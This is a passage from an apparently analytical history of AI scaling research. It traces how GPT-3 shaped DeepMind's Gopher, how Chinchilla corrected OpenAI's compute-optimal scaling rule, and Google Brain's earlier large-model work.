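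Jack Rae, who led the project, sounded more enthusiastic about scale when he briefed reporters. "This is not an area that has plateaued," he said, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind Tests the Limits of Large AI Language Systems With 280-Billion-Parameter Model*. The team evidently believed that scaling language models worked, but it was still looking for clever new techniques, which Amodei thought mattered little. Its position was closer to the "weak scaling hypothesis" that Gwern had attributed to DeepMind, in which researchers find a good design first and then make it bigger.

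Gopher also leaves DeepMind's commitment to scaling uncertain, because nobody outside the laboratory knows what share of its compute the model used. OpenAI reportedly put more than half of its compute into the GPT-3 project. DeepMind had access to Google's chips, so it could have trained a larger model than GPT-3 with a much smaller share.

### Who did the work

Rae and colleagues list each person's contributions. Irving was one of six people who designed the model and its training strategies, one of two who worked on low-precision training, and one of nine research advisers. He also worked on the dialogue experiments, helped write the introduction and conclusion, and is listed first among the writers of the discussion. He and Rae were the paper's corresponding authors.

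Low-precision training saves memory by storing each parameter with fewer digits, but small adjustments can get lost. Suppose the computer can store 1.00 and 1.01 but nothing in between, and a training step should change a parameter from 1.00 to 1.001. Ordinary rounding would return it to 1.00 every time, so it would never change. DeepMind used stochastic rounding, which would choose 1.01 one time in ten and 1.00 the other nine, so that small changes add up correctly on average. The team later found that this did not fully match the results of more precise training.

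Irving was therefore closely involved in the engineering as well as giving advice. Because his name appears outside the list of advisers, which also includes Hassabis, it is less likely to be there out of courtesy. But he is not credited with obtaining the compute, starting the project, building the dataset or splitting the model across chips.

Rae, the first designer listed, was working at DeepMind before Irving arrived. According to AI Engineer, a conference organiser, his early research was on neural networks with an external memory. He developed ways for a network to read and write only a small part of that memory at a time, which made much larger memories practical. He also helped introduce Sonnet, DeepMind's open-source software for building neural networks from reusable parts.

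This experience was useful for language modeling, because a model has to keep track of what it read earlier. It is weaker evidence that DeepMind discovered scaling for itself, because research on memory was a search for better network designs, which OpenAI's scaling enthusiasts thought mattered less than size. Rae's career shows that DeepMind already employed people who could build a model like Gopher and lead the work, but not that they would have asked for 280 billion parameters without OpenAI's example.

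Dozens of other DeepMind researchers worked on Gopher. Their involvement is better evidence of OpenAI's influence than Irving's own authorship, because it suggests that the approach had spread beyond him. But they could have adopted it because of GPT-3, without Irving's influence.

People also moved the other way, and OpenAI learned from staff who had scaled models at DeepMind. Rae and colleagues note that one contributor had already left for OpenAI by the time their paper came out. Rae announced in July 2022 that he was joining OpenAI, according to IQ.wiki's *Jack Rae*. He contributed to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and later led work on reasoning for Google's Gemini models.

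### What Gopher took from OpenAI

DeepMind borrowed a good deal from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Rae and colleagues are open about most of it.

| Part of the project | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Basic network design | GPT-2's version of Google's Transformer, with two changes |
| Way of representing word order | Transformer-XL, a 2019 design by other researchers |
| Length of training | 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3 |
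| Testing with a few examples in the input | GPT-3 |
| Some of the tests for social bias | GPT-3 |
| Training text | MassiveText, DeepMind's own collection of web pages, books, news and code |
| Software and chips | Google's and DeepMind's own |

By mid-2020, OpenAI had published all of its work listed in the table, so DeepMind could have copied it without hiring anyone. The similarities are therefore good evidence that DeepMind's researchers studied OpenAI's papers, but very little evidence of Irving's influence. Signs that a recruit had shared knowledge of what went wrong in earlier training runs would be more revealing, but a list of methods rarely shows that kind of help.

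The introduction to the Gopher paper suggests what had impressed the team. Rae and colleagues credit two groups with independently finding that error falls predictably as models grow. One group studied recurrent networks, an older design, and the other, Kaplan and colleagues, studied Transformers. Rae and colleagues then write that GPT-3 "realised in practice" the gains researchers had predicted.

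The Gopher paper dates MassiveText to November 2020, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-3 and thirteen months before DeepMind published Gopher. DeepMind therefore responded much faster than the publication dates suggest. Six months is enough time for a laboratory to react to a rival's model and to collect and filter 10.5 terabytes of text, but it would have been very short for people who had never thought about large language models. The groundwork could have come from Rae and DeepMind's other language researchers, from Irving, or from both.

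The influence of OpenAI's safety team is clearer in the paper's reasoning. Rae and colleagues call the use of language models in building safe AI "a central motivation of our work". They explain that people will sometimes need to discuss subtle cases with an AI system before it can do what they want. Several methods for supervising very capable systems, including the debate method that Irving had worked on at OpenAI, would also require models that can follow human arguments. They give this as a reason to build highly capable models.

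Irving, Christiano and Amodei had made almost the same case at OpenAI in 2019. Two years later it appeared in a DeepMind paper, in a discussion section that Irving helped write. Rae, Irving and Weidinger also signed DeepMind's announcement of Gopher, *Language modelling at scale* (2021), which the company published under the heading "Responsibility & Safety".

This is the best published evidence that Irving brought part of OpenAI's culture with him. It is still hard to tell whether the safety argument influenced DeepMind's decision to build Gopher. The argument comes near the end of the paper, while the introduction opens with the connection between language and intelligence, going back to Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. Irving may have used the safety argument to help win approval for Gopher, or he may have added it to a project DeepMind wanted for other reasons.

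### Why Hassabis doubted language models

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and ran it until he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded him as head of the laboratory, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Both men were research advisers on Gopher, but Hassabis had been sceptical of language models for most of DeepMind's history.

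He explained why to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, whose history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, came out in 2026. In the excerpt published by UX Magazine, Mallaby writes that DeepMind had dismissed the hypothesis "that language is intelligence expressed" as mistaken in its original business plan. Hassabis thought of language as a system of symbols and did not see how a machine could learn what the symbols meant without experiencing the world.

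Researchers call this the grounding problem. Hassabis gave the example of AI systems from the 1990s, which might have stored the fact that a dog has legs but had no way to connect the word "legs" with the right part of a picture of a real dog. He also used to ask himself how much someone would know after reading all of Wikipedia. He thought they would know a great deal, but probably not what it feels like to pick up a glass, or that the glass will smash if they drop it.

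His second doubt was about quantity. He had assumed that the variety of human behaviour was practically endless, perhaps 10^50 bits of information, so no collection of text could capture much of it. He now thinks the figure is closer to 10^13, because the internet holds roughly fourteen trillion words and models trained on it seem to understand most human experience. The numbers are very loose, and he mixes bits with words, but his view changed a great deal, since on his old estimate training on the whole internet would have achieved almost nothing.

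These beliefs affected what DeepMind built. In UX Magazine's *Inside the Infinity Machine*, the transcript of a podcast interview, Mallaby describes a project from around 2017 called Gaia. DeepMind's researchers suspected that human intelligence had developed through contact with nature, which is much less regular than a city or a video game. They built a simulated landscape in which AI agents would learn by trial and error to do things like pick apples. The simulation was too complicated for the compute they had. An agent could make ten million attempts without finding an apple, which left it with no reward to learn from.

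Mallaby says Hassabis was unimpressed by GPT-1 and GPT-2 and "reversed his position in 2020 when GPT-3 came out". GPT-3's answers looked too intelligent for him to keep dismissing them as regurgitated text. By then Irving had been at DeepMind for more than half a year, and had brought a memo defending almost exactly the hypothesis that DeepMind's business plan had rejected. Nobody has reported whether Hassabis read the memo, but if he did, it was evidently not enough to change his mind before GPT-3 came out.

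There are reasons to believe this account. Hassabis calls his doubts a misjudgement, when the leader of an established laboratory would normally prefer to claim foresight. Mallaby also interviewed him often over almost three years. However, the statement about 2020 is Mallaby's summary, and Hassabis was looking back after ChatGPT had made language models famous.

Part of his explanation also can't apply to 2020. He told Mallaby that language models learn about the real world partly from the people hired to give them feedback, who have experienced it. But OpenAI had not trained the original GPT-3 on human feedback, so he must have concluded this later. The quality of GPT-3's writing could have changed his mind at the time.

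GPT-3 surprised many others too, including Gwern. In February 2024 Hassabis said that the success of scaling had surprised almost everyone, including the people who first worked on it, according to the transcript of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*. This claim is slightly convenient for Hassabis, who had doubted scaling himself. It is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's account that he gave it a fifty-fifty chance in 2019.

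The matter was still open at DeepMind after it published Gopher. Seven weeks later, in January 2022, Google DeepMind's podcast devoted an episode to language models and whether teaching a computer about language was enough to create general intelligence. Irving was one of five researchers interviewed.

### A laboratory that liked problems it could solve

Hassabis's opinions may not fully explain the delay. In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay written after ChatGPT's release, a former DeepMind employee attributes the delay mainly to how the laboratory worked. The writer has no doubt that DeepMind had the skill and the money.

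Part of the trouble was that GPT-3 did not solve a problem with a clear end point. DeepMind had made its name with problems that did, such as beating the best human players at Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. In 2019 nobody could say how much training a language model would need before the results became interesting, and benchmarks could not capture the experience of talking to GPT-3.

The former employee also blames academic publishing. Researchers at DeepMind gained status from papers in leading journals and conferences, where reviewers often reject engineering work because it lacks new ideas. Building a bigger version of an existing model would not have appealed to an ambitious scientist. Relatively few of GPT-3's authors had the usual academic background in machine learning, and OpenAI respected engineers more. OpenAI also needed to prove itself in 2019, when many people thought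 it lacked focus.

Mallaby's book gives a similar picture. In a passage quoted in *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hassabis and his colleagues disparage OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". Sutskever, by contrast, loved that OpenAI revered engineers. The former employee wrote years before Mallaby's book came out, so the two accounts support each other.

The argument about publishing is weaker. GPT-3's paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the field's most important conferences, and the former employee, who got this wrong in an earlier version of the essay, had to correct it. DeepMind had also done a lot of heavy engineering at a comparable scale for its game-playing systems. Its scientists were evidently willing to use brute force when they could measure whether they were winning.

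The lack of a clear goal is therefore the more convincing reason. It would also explain why GPT-3 made such a difference. Once OpenAI had published the model's results, DeepMind's researchers had scores to beat, and they knew how to work on that kind of problem. They tested Gopher on 152 tasks and reported how often it scored higher.

This kind of culture would have made Irving's job harder. In his memo, he asked people to invest in something with no clear target, based on an argument. Hassabis and his colleagues respected clever ideas, but when they founded the company, they had rejected the idea that language was enough.

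### How much each cause explains

GPT-3 is the best explanation for DeepMind's decision to spend heavily on a language model. Hao and Mallaby both name it, although she approached the story through OpenAI and he through Hassabis. Rae and colleagues treat GPT-3 as the practical proof that scaling worked. The timing also fits, since Gopher's training text was ready about six months after GPT-3 was announced. In this report's terms, Gopher was mostly a demonstration effect.

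DeepMind's existing staff best explain how it responded to GPT-3 so quickly. Rae led the project, and DeepMind already had the software and a long record of large training runs. Hardly any of this came from OpenAI. Without these people, DeepMind could have been just as impressed by GPT-3 but taken much longer to match it.

Irving's part is harder to measure. The strongest argument for his influence comes from comparing DeepMind with other companies that saw the same result. Hao reports that researchers at Meta also asked for more resources after GPT-3, but that their leaders were not interested. Google's leaders turned down Jeff Dean's plan for one giant model. DeepMind's leaders did act, and one difference was that they had Irving, a respected senior researcher from OpenAI who could explain the result and assure them that it was not a fluke.

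But DeepMind differed from Meta and Google Research in other ways. It existed to build general intelligence, so its leaders had more reason to care about a model that seemed to bring this closer. Hassabis also had the authority to change direction once he had changed his mind. And other companies were building models on GPT-3's scale without Irving's involvement. Jurassic-1, a model with 178 billion parameters, already existed when Gopher came out, and Microsoft and Nvidia had announced one with 530 billion.

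Irving seems to have influenced the purpose of Gopher more than DeepMind's decision to build it. DeepMind would probably have trained a model of that size even if he had stayed at OpenAI, though perhaps some months later. It might have used the model less for safety research, and the paper might not have called safety a central motivation. If OpenAI had never built GPT-3, DeepMind would probably not have trained such a large model in 2020 or 2021, whatever Irving wrote.

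Dated records from inside DeepMind could overturn this judgement, especially the request for Gopher's compute and the reply to it. Rae and colleagues credit Lorrayne Bennett, Jeff Stanway and Kareem Ayoub with managing the project's resources, so such a record presumably exists. If managers approved a very large language model before May 2020 and cited Irving's memo, then Irving mattered far more than Hao's account suggests, and GPT-3 mattered less. If they approved it in the same months but cited only Rae's results, that would be evidence that DeepMind had reached the decision on its own. If they approved it in the summer of 2020 and mentioned GPT-3, the memo could still have played a part, and one would need to see who wrote the request and whether it repeated Irving's arguments.

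## DeepMind's Chinchilla result and the correction of OpenAI's scaling rule

DeepMind borrowed heavily from GPT-3 when it built Gopher. A few months later, its researchers concluded that both models were far too large for the amount of text they had been trained on. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022) introduced Chinchilla, which was a quarter of Gopher's size, used about the same training compute and did better on nearly every test. The result corrected a rule that OpenAI had published two years earlier, so the two laboratories influenced each other.

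### Two rules for spending compute

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Both laboratories used the familiar rule of thumb for training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. With a fixed compute budget, doubling the parameters therefore halves the number of tokens the model can be trained on.

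Kaplan and colleagues found that, to minimize prediction error, the number of parameters should grow as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, as the square root of compute. In each rule the two exponents add up to 1 because compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens.

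The difference becomes large as budgets grow:

| Increase in compute | OpenAI's rule | DeepMind's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times the parameters, 1.9 times the tokens | 3.2 times as many of each |
| 100 times | 29 times the parameters, 3.5 times the tokens | 10 times as many of each |

The formula also gives the approximate compute for the three models:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
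|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.04 × 10^23 | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.88 × 10^23 | 20 |

The formula is approximate, so Chinchilla appears to have used 17% more compute than Gopher. DeepMind's own count was about 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP for each model.

If DeepMind had then obtained ten times as much compute, scaling up Gopher by OpenAI's rule would have produced a model with about 1.5 trillion parameters, trained on 560 billion tokens, or 0.4 tokens per parameter. Scaling up Chinchilla by DeepMind's rule would have produced a model with about 220 billion parameters, trained on 4.4 trillion tokens, which is still 20 tokens per parameter.

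OpenAI had followed its own rule only loosely. With GPT-3's compute, Kaplan and colleagues' constants give a model of roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on an adjustment for the number of tokens processed at each step. DeepMind seems to have followed GPT-3 more closely than it followed the rule. It used all of Gopher's extra compute to add parameters, whereas under OpenAI's rule some of it would have gone to training on more text, for a total of about 340 billion tokens.

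Other developers did much the same. Jurassic-1 also used 300 billion tokens, and Microsoft and Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter model used 270 billion. This was a demonstration effect, in which laboratories copied a number from a successful model even though the theory behind that model did not quite support it.

Kaplan and colleagues had also warned in their paper that their rule would eventually contradict their other formulas. The rule increased training text so slowly as compute grew that the predicted error would fall below the minimum those formulas allowed for that amount of text. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though they thought either number could be off by a factor of ten. The corresponding compute was about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than twice what Gopher used, so Gopher was already close to the scale at which they expected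 the rule to fail.

### Three ways to find the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split in three ways:

1. They trained models of various sizes, from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, for four different lengths of time each. They then picked out the model with the lowest error at each level of compute. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.50.
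2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against size, the error formed a valley, because the smallest models had too little capacity and the largest had seen too little text. The bottom of the valley gave an exponent of 0.49.
3. They fitted one formula to the final errors from both sets of experiments, which gave an exponent of 0.46.

The formula in the third method was:

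error ≈ E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, since nobody can predict every word a person will write. The second term is the extra error from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra error from limited training text.

Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered precise values for these constants from comments in the source files of DeepMind's paper. E was 1.6934, A was 406.4, B was 410.7, α was 0.3392 and β was 0.2849. With those values, the formula gives:

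| Model | Error from limited size | Error from limited text | Total error, including E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |

Gopher's limited training text added about four times as much error as its limited size. Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher, which raised its error slightly, but training on more text lowered the error by more than twice that amount.

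Replacing D with compute ÷ 6N and finding the N that minimizes the error gives the best split for any budget. That N grows as compute to the power β ÷ (α + β), which is 0.2849 ÷ 0.6241, or about 0.46.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods put the best model size for Gopher's compute between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose 70 billion and trained Chinchilla on a slightly different mixture of the text it had collected for Gopher.

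| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, a varied set of 62 tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| Harder reading-comprehension questions | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Common sense about physical objects | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 exam subjects and did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Its average score was also above the 63.4% that forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023, more than a year later. Because it was a quarter of Gopher's size, it cost much less to run.

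The comparison had some flaws. DeepMind also improved the procedure that adjusts the parameters and changed how it divided text into tokens. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged this risk and put more weight on tests where they thought it was smaller. They also had only two large models to compare. Still, they had predicted the result before they trained Chinchilla, and the gains were so broad that leaked test questions are unlikely to explain them.

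### Why OpenAI's rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, had skewed OpenAI's rule. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, which reduces the error. OpenAI had used one long schedule for every model, designed for about 130 billion tokens. If researchers stop such a run early, the learning rate is still high and the model looks worse than it would with a schedule that fit the run. Short runs, and therefore small amounts of text, would seem less useful than they are.

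The explanation was plausible but mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, approximately reproduced OpenAI's experiment on two collections of web text and then corrected one feature at a time. They measured the exponent for parameters after each change:

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.864 | 0.835 |
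| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune other settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The exponent in the first row is higher than 0.73 because the 0.73 figure includes a further correction that Kaplan and colleagues made for the number of tokens processed at each step. Without that correction, their exponent was 0.88.

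The largest error came from leaving the last layer, which turns a model's calculations into predictions about the next token, out of the compute count. This layer's share of the compute rises from about a tenth in large models to about nine tenths in the smallest. OpenAI therefore greatly underestimated how much compute its small models used.

The warm-up also made the rule favour more parameters. Training starts with a very low learning rate and raises it gradually, and OpenAI used about 1.6 billion tokens for this phase whatever the model's size. Small models needed extra text just to get through it, but larger models did not, so the best amount of text seemed to grow very slowly with model size.

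Porian and colleagues found that changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference. In their final set-up, they got DeepMind's rule without lowering the learning rate during training.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. OpenAI had not counted embedding parameters, which mainly store a list of numbers for each token in a model's vocabulary. These make up a tiny share of a large model but can be half of a small one. When Pearce and Song applied DeepMind's formula to the small models OpenAI had studied, without counting embeddings, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73.

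Their simulation assumed that DeepMind's formula was correct, so it cannot prove that the formula is correct. Porian and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they trained their own models in more than 900 runs. Both studies trace the mistake largely to how OpenAI measured small models, which distorted its predictions for models a hundred times larger.

DeepMind's paper had faults too. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted its third method and got an exponent of about 0.51, closer to the results of the other two methods. With their constants, Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher falls from 0.046 to about 0.026. They also argued that DeepMind had greatly overstated its precision, which DeepMind's researchers acknowledged. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed this from DeepMind's graphs and found that the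 margin of uncertainty should have been more than forty times as wide. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reported systematic biases in the valley method.

Chinchilla's practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter has held up. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that DeepMind's stated parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from the standard calculation based on its models' designs. They repeated the analysis with three ways of counting parameters and got about the same ratio each time.

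### How the result spread

DeepMind published its result first as a preprint and then at the NeurIPS conference as *An Empirical Analysis of Compute-Optimal Large Language Model Training* (2022). The rule was also easy for other developers to copy: train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For GPT-3's compute, the rule gives a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens.

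The chip company Cerebras is the clearest case of a company learning the rule from the paper. Its researchers tested 20 tokens per parameter on a different body of text for *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) and found it close to the best choice. To compare their results with DeepMind's, they estimated points from a graph in the Chinchilla paper. They would hardly have needed to do this if Cerebras had learned the rule from a recruit with access to DeepMind's data.

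Porian and colleagues also cite papers on Meta's Llama models and from the Chinese company DeepSeek as confirming that the new rule produced better models. By 2024, however, developers were using far more training data than the rule called for. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the example of Llama 3, whose 70-billion-parameter version was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter.

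These developers had a reason to depart from DeepMind's rule, which minimises error for a given amount of training compute but leaves out the compute later used to answer users. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives the example of a company that wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use. The company could instead train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text, which would reduce the total compute for training and use by 28%.

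OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites the Chinchilla paper as one of five sources for the idea that error falls predictably with compute, and compares GPT-4's results with Chinchilla's. OpenAI's researchers therefore knew the paper, but the citation does not show whether they followed its advice on model size. They credited the formula they used to predict GPT-4's error to earlier work by Tom Henighan, who co-wrote OpenAI's original scaling laws paper.

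Two researchers who co-wrote the Chinchilla paper had also moved to OpenAI by then. Jack Rae announced his move four months after DeepMind published the result, and OpenAI credited him mainly with work on testing GPT-4. Trevor Cai worked closer to pretraining, as the lead for throughput, the speed at which the training system processed data. He could have brought practical knowledge from DeepMind, but OpenAI could learn the rule itself from the paper in March 2022 without hiring anyone.

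Cai later spoke publicly for OpenAI's approach to scaling. The slides for his August 2024 talk at a chip conference, *Predictable Scaling and Infrastructure*, trace the subject from a 2017 OpenAI experiment through GPT-4 and do not mention Chinchilla. The talk was mostly about hardware, so the omission proves little, but it illustrates how a recruit can adopt a new employer's version of the history, which makes influence harder to trace from later recollections.

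Anthropic's response to the correction is harder still to assess, because the company generally did not publish its research on capabilities. It would be surprising if its founders Kaplan and McCandlish had ignored a correction to their own paper. The compute target in Anthropic's 2023 investor pitch, 10^25 FLOP, is consistent with either rule. Under DeepMind's rule, that much compute would train a model with about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. Extending GPT-3 by OpenAI's old rule would give about 2.2 trillion parameters and 760 billion tokens.

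Irving was not among Chinchilla's 22 authors, so nothing in the paper suggests that the correction depended on DeepMind's best-known recruit from OpenAI. DeepMind took the question and the formula for compute from OpenAI's paper and found a better answer with its own experiments. This is evidence against the simple account that other laboratories just learned from OpenAI, but weaker evidence against the claim that OpenAI influenced the decision to scale, because DeepMind had spent heavily on Gopher before Chinchilla changed how laboratories scaled.

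### When the recipes became secret

The GPT-3 and Gopher papers gave each model's parameter count and number of training tokens, so outsiders can tell that DeepMind trained Gopher on the same number of tokens as OpenAI used for GPT-3. With GPT-4, OpenAI began withholding such details, including the model's size, training compute, training method and dataset construction, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

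OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's parameter count or number of training tokens, which would have been the best evidence for tracing technical influence. With those figures, anyone could have checked whether OpenAI had moved from GPT-3's ratio of tokens to parameters towards Chinchilla's. It is impossible to tell from the GPT-4 report whether OpenAI adopted Chinchilla's rule, had already corrected its own, or used something better than either.

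OpenAI still published a long list of contributors, so outsiders could follow people more easily than methods. That can lead a history to overstate how much ideas spread through staff moves. A researcher who changes labs is named on papers from both, but when a team takes an idea from another lab's published graph, there is no record of it unless the team mentions it.

OpenAI also said it had predicted GPT-4's final error from much smaller training runs, some using about a ten-thousandth of the compute. This is good evidence that it was still relying on scaling laws in 2023. But a curve relating error to total compute does not show how a laboratory divides that compute between parameters and text.

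When developers disclose their models' sizes and token counts, the ratio of tokens to parameters still provides some evidence of Chinchilla's influence, but it has become harder to interpret. A developer that trained a model on 20 tokens per parameter in 2022 was very probably following Chinchilla. A later model trained on 200 tokens per parameter might reflect DeepMind's work, the cost of serving users, or the developer's own experiments.

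Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 therefore goes back to older public results. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed DeepMind's models from 2022, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still uses GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla to explain the rule. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of OpenAI's and DeepMind's formulas. On one full set of training results, the combined formula had about half the error of DeepMind's within the range used for fitting, but it was only slightly better for predictions furthest outside that range. These studies provide a good deal of evidence about which rule was right, but almost no information about what the leading laboratories now do.

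Outsiders can also compare finished models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into a single scale of ability, so that even models never evaluated on the same test can be compared. The method needs no assumption about training compute, so it is useful when developers keep that secret. It can show that two laboratories' models improved at about the same time, but not whether one laboratory learned from the other, because different training recipes can produce equally capable models.

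## Google's own scaling research and its turn after ChatGPT

Google Brain offers the best evidence that a laboratory could take up scaling without OpenAI's help. Its researchers were building unusually large neural networks before OpenAI existed, and in 2018 one of them called for a supercomputer to train a language model with 100 billion parameters. But Google did not pool its resources to build a single model until 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed its management.

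### Scaling at Google before GPT-3

Jeff Dean, who helped found Google Brain in 2011, had written his 1990 undergraduate thesis on training neural networks across many processors. He recalled in the Latent Space podcast interview *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* thinking that neural networks were the right idea but needed far more computing power than anyone then had. When he took them up again at Google, he "really just felt like we should scale up".

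Andrew Ng helped Dean start Brain and later led the Baidu group that hired Amodei, so Google's ideas about scale may have reached OpenAI through Amodei as well as Sutskever.

Google's experience with large amounts of text goes back further. Dean and his colleague Noam Shazeer talked to Patel about Google's language models of 2007, which helped with translation. These models counted how often short runs of words occurred in as many as two trillion tokens of text, and did not use neural networks. The translations kept improving as the researchers added more text.

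Shazeer, who joined Google in 2000, became its most persistent advocate of large language models. In January 2017 he and his colleagues published a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary, or dense, network uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts network is sparse, because a router picks only a few of its many smaller networks, or experts, to process each token. A layer with 1,000 experts of equal size that uses two at a time stores 500 times as many parameters as it uses on any one token.

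The largest of these 2017 models had 137 billion parameters, not far short of GPT-3's 175 billion. That June, Shazeer and seven others published the Transformer, which used AI chips efficiently and was much easier to scale up than earlier designs.

Shazeer (2025), in *Hot Chips Keynote*, reused slides from a 2018 talk. For one comparison, he had trained two Transformers on Wikipedia without its article on Abraham Lincoln, then had each generate one. The 33-million-parameter model's output described Lincoln as "an American voodoo activist and former alcoholic". The 5-billion-parameter model produced a sober biography of a lawyer who became president, but it gave his birthplace as New Jersey and listed him as the nineteenth president instead of the sixteenth. The larger model had more than three times as many parameters as GPT-2, which OpenAI had not yet announced.

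Shazeer then worked out what a much larger model would need:

6 × 100 billion parameters × 100 billion tokens = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

To finish in a week, a computer would have to do about 10^17 operations per second. His next slide read "So build a supercomputer". The model he had in mind would have taken about a fifth of the compute OpenAI later used for GPT-3.

Shazeer also assumed that the training text should grow in step with the model, so a model ten times as large would take a hundred times as much compute to train. This was closer to DeepMind's later Chinchilla rule than to OpenAI's, although he allowed only one token per parameter rather than Chinchilla's 20 or so.

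Shazeer chose these slides in 2025 because they had aged well, and he followed them with one that read "I Told You So". But the arithmetic is from 2018, and it strongly suggests that he already believed in scaling. His thinking was not completely independent of OpenAI. He credited Radford and his colleagues there, who had released GPT-1 in June 2018, with the idea of training a model to predict text and then adapting it to many tasks.

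The slides also count against Ellen's claims that Google refrained from training on copyrighted text and that nobody had heard of training on a library-sized collection. Shazeer named Common Crawl, an enormous archive of web pages, as a source of trillions of words. Google used it in 2019 to train the language model T5, and much of what people publish on the web is under copyright.

Google had been building larger language models for years by the time OpenAI announced GPT-3. In January 2020 it described Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation.

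| Date | Google model | Parameters | Type | Before GPT-3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Mixture of experts | 137 billion | Sparse | Yes |
| June 2017 | Transformer | 213 million | Dense | Yes |
| 2018 | Shazeer's Wikipedia model | 5 billion | Dense | Yes |
| October 2019 | T5 | 11 billion | Dense | Yes |
| January 2020 | Meena | 2.6 billion | Dense | Yes |
| June 2020 | GShard | 600 billion | Sparse | No, a month after |
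| January 2021 | Switch Transformer | 1.6 trillion | Sparse | No |
| April 2022 | PaLM | 540 billion | Dense | No |

### What the large numbers meant

This table makes Google's sparse models look more impressive than they should. The largest Switch Transformer had about 140 times as many parameters as T5 but did only about a seventh as much arithmetic on each piece of text. Shazeer summarized the mixture of experts as "More Parameters" and "Not more computation". It was a clever way to avoid the extra computation that OpenAI chose to use for GPT-3, which took roughly ten times as much compute as T5.

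GShard is still important evidence because of its date. Google published it about a month after OpenAI announced GPT-3, so the project must have begun before that announcement. GShard, which Shazeer co-wrote, says in its abstract (listed in Google Research's *Noam Shazeer*) that scaling "has been critical for improving the model quality" in many practical applications. But the model translated a hundred languages into English, so its builders were scaling up a product Google already had. This fits Gwern's view of Brain as a practical laboratory.

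PaLM was a different kind of project. It was a dense, general-purpose language model, and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens using 6,144 of its own AI chips, called TPUs:

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Training PaLM took about eight times as much computation as training GPT-3 and five times as much as training Gopher. Google announced PaLM seven months before ChatGPT came out, so it didn't need ChatGPT to learn that scaling worked, though it may have needed GPT-3. Google tested PaLM largely as OpenAI had tested GPT-3, by putting a few examples of each task in the input.

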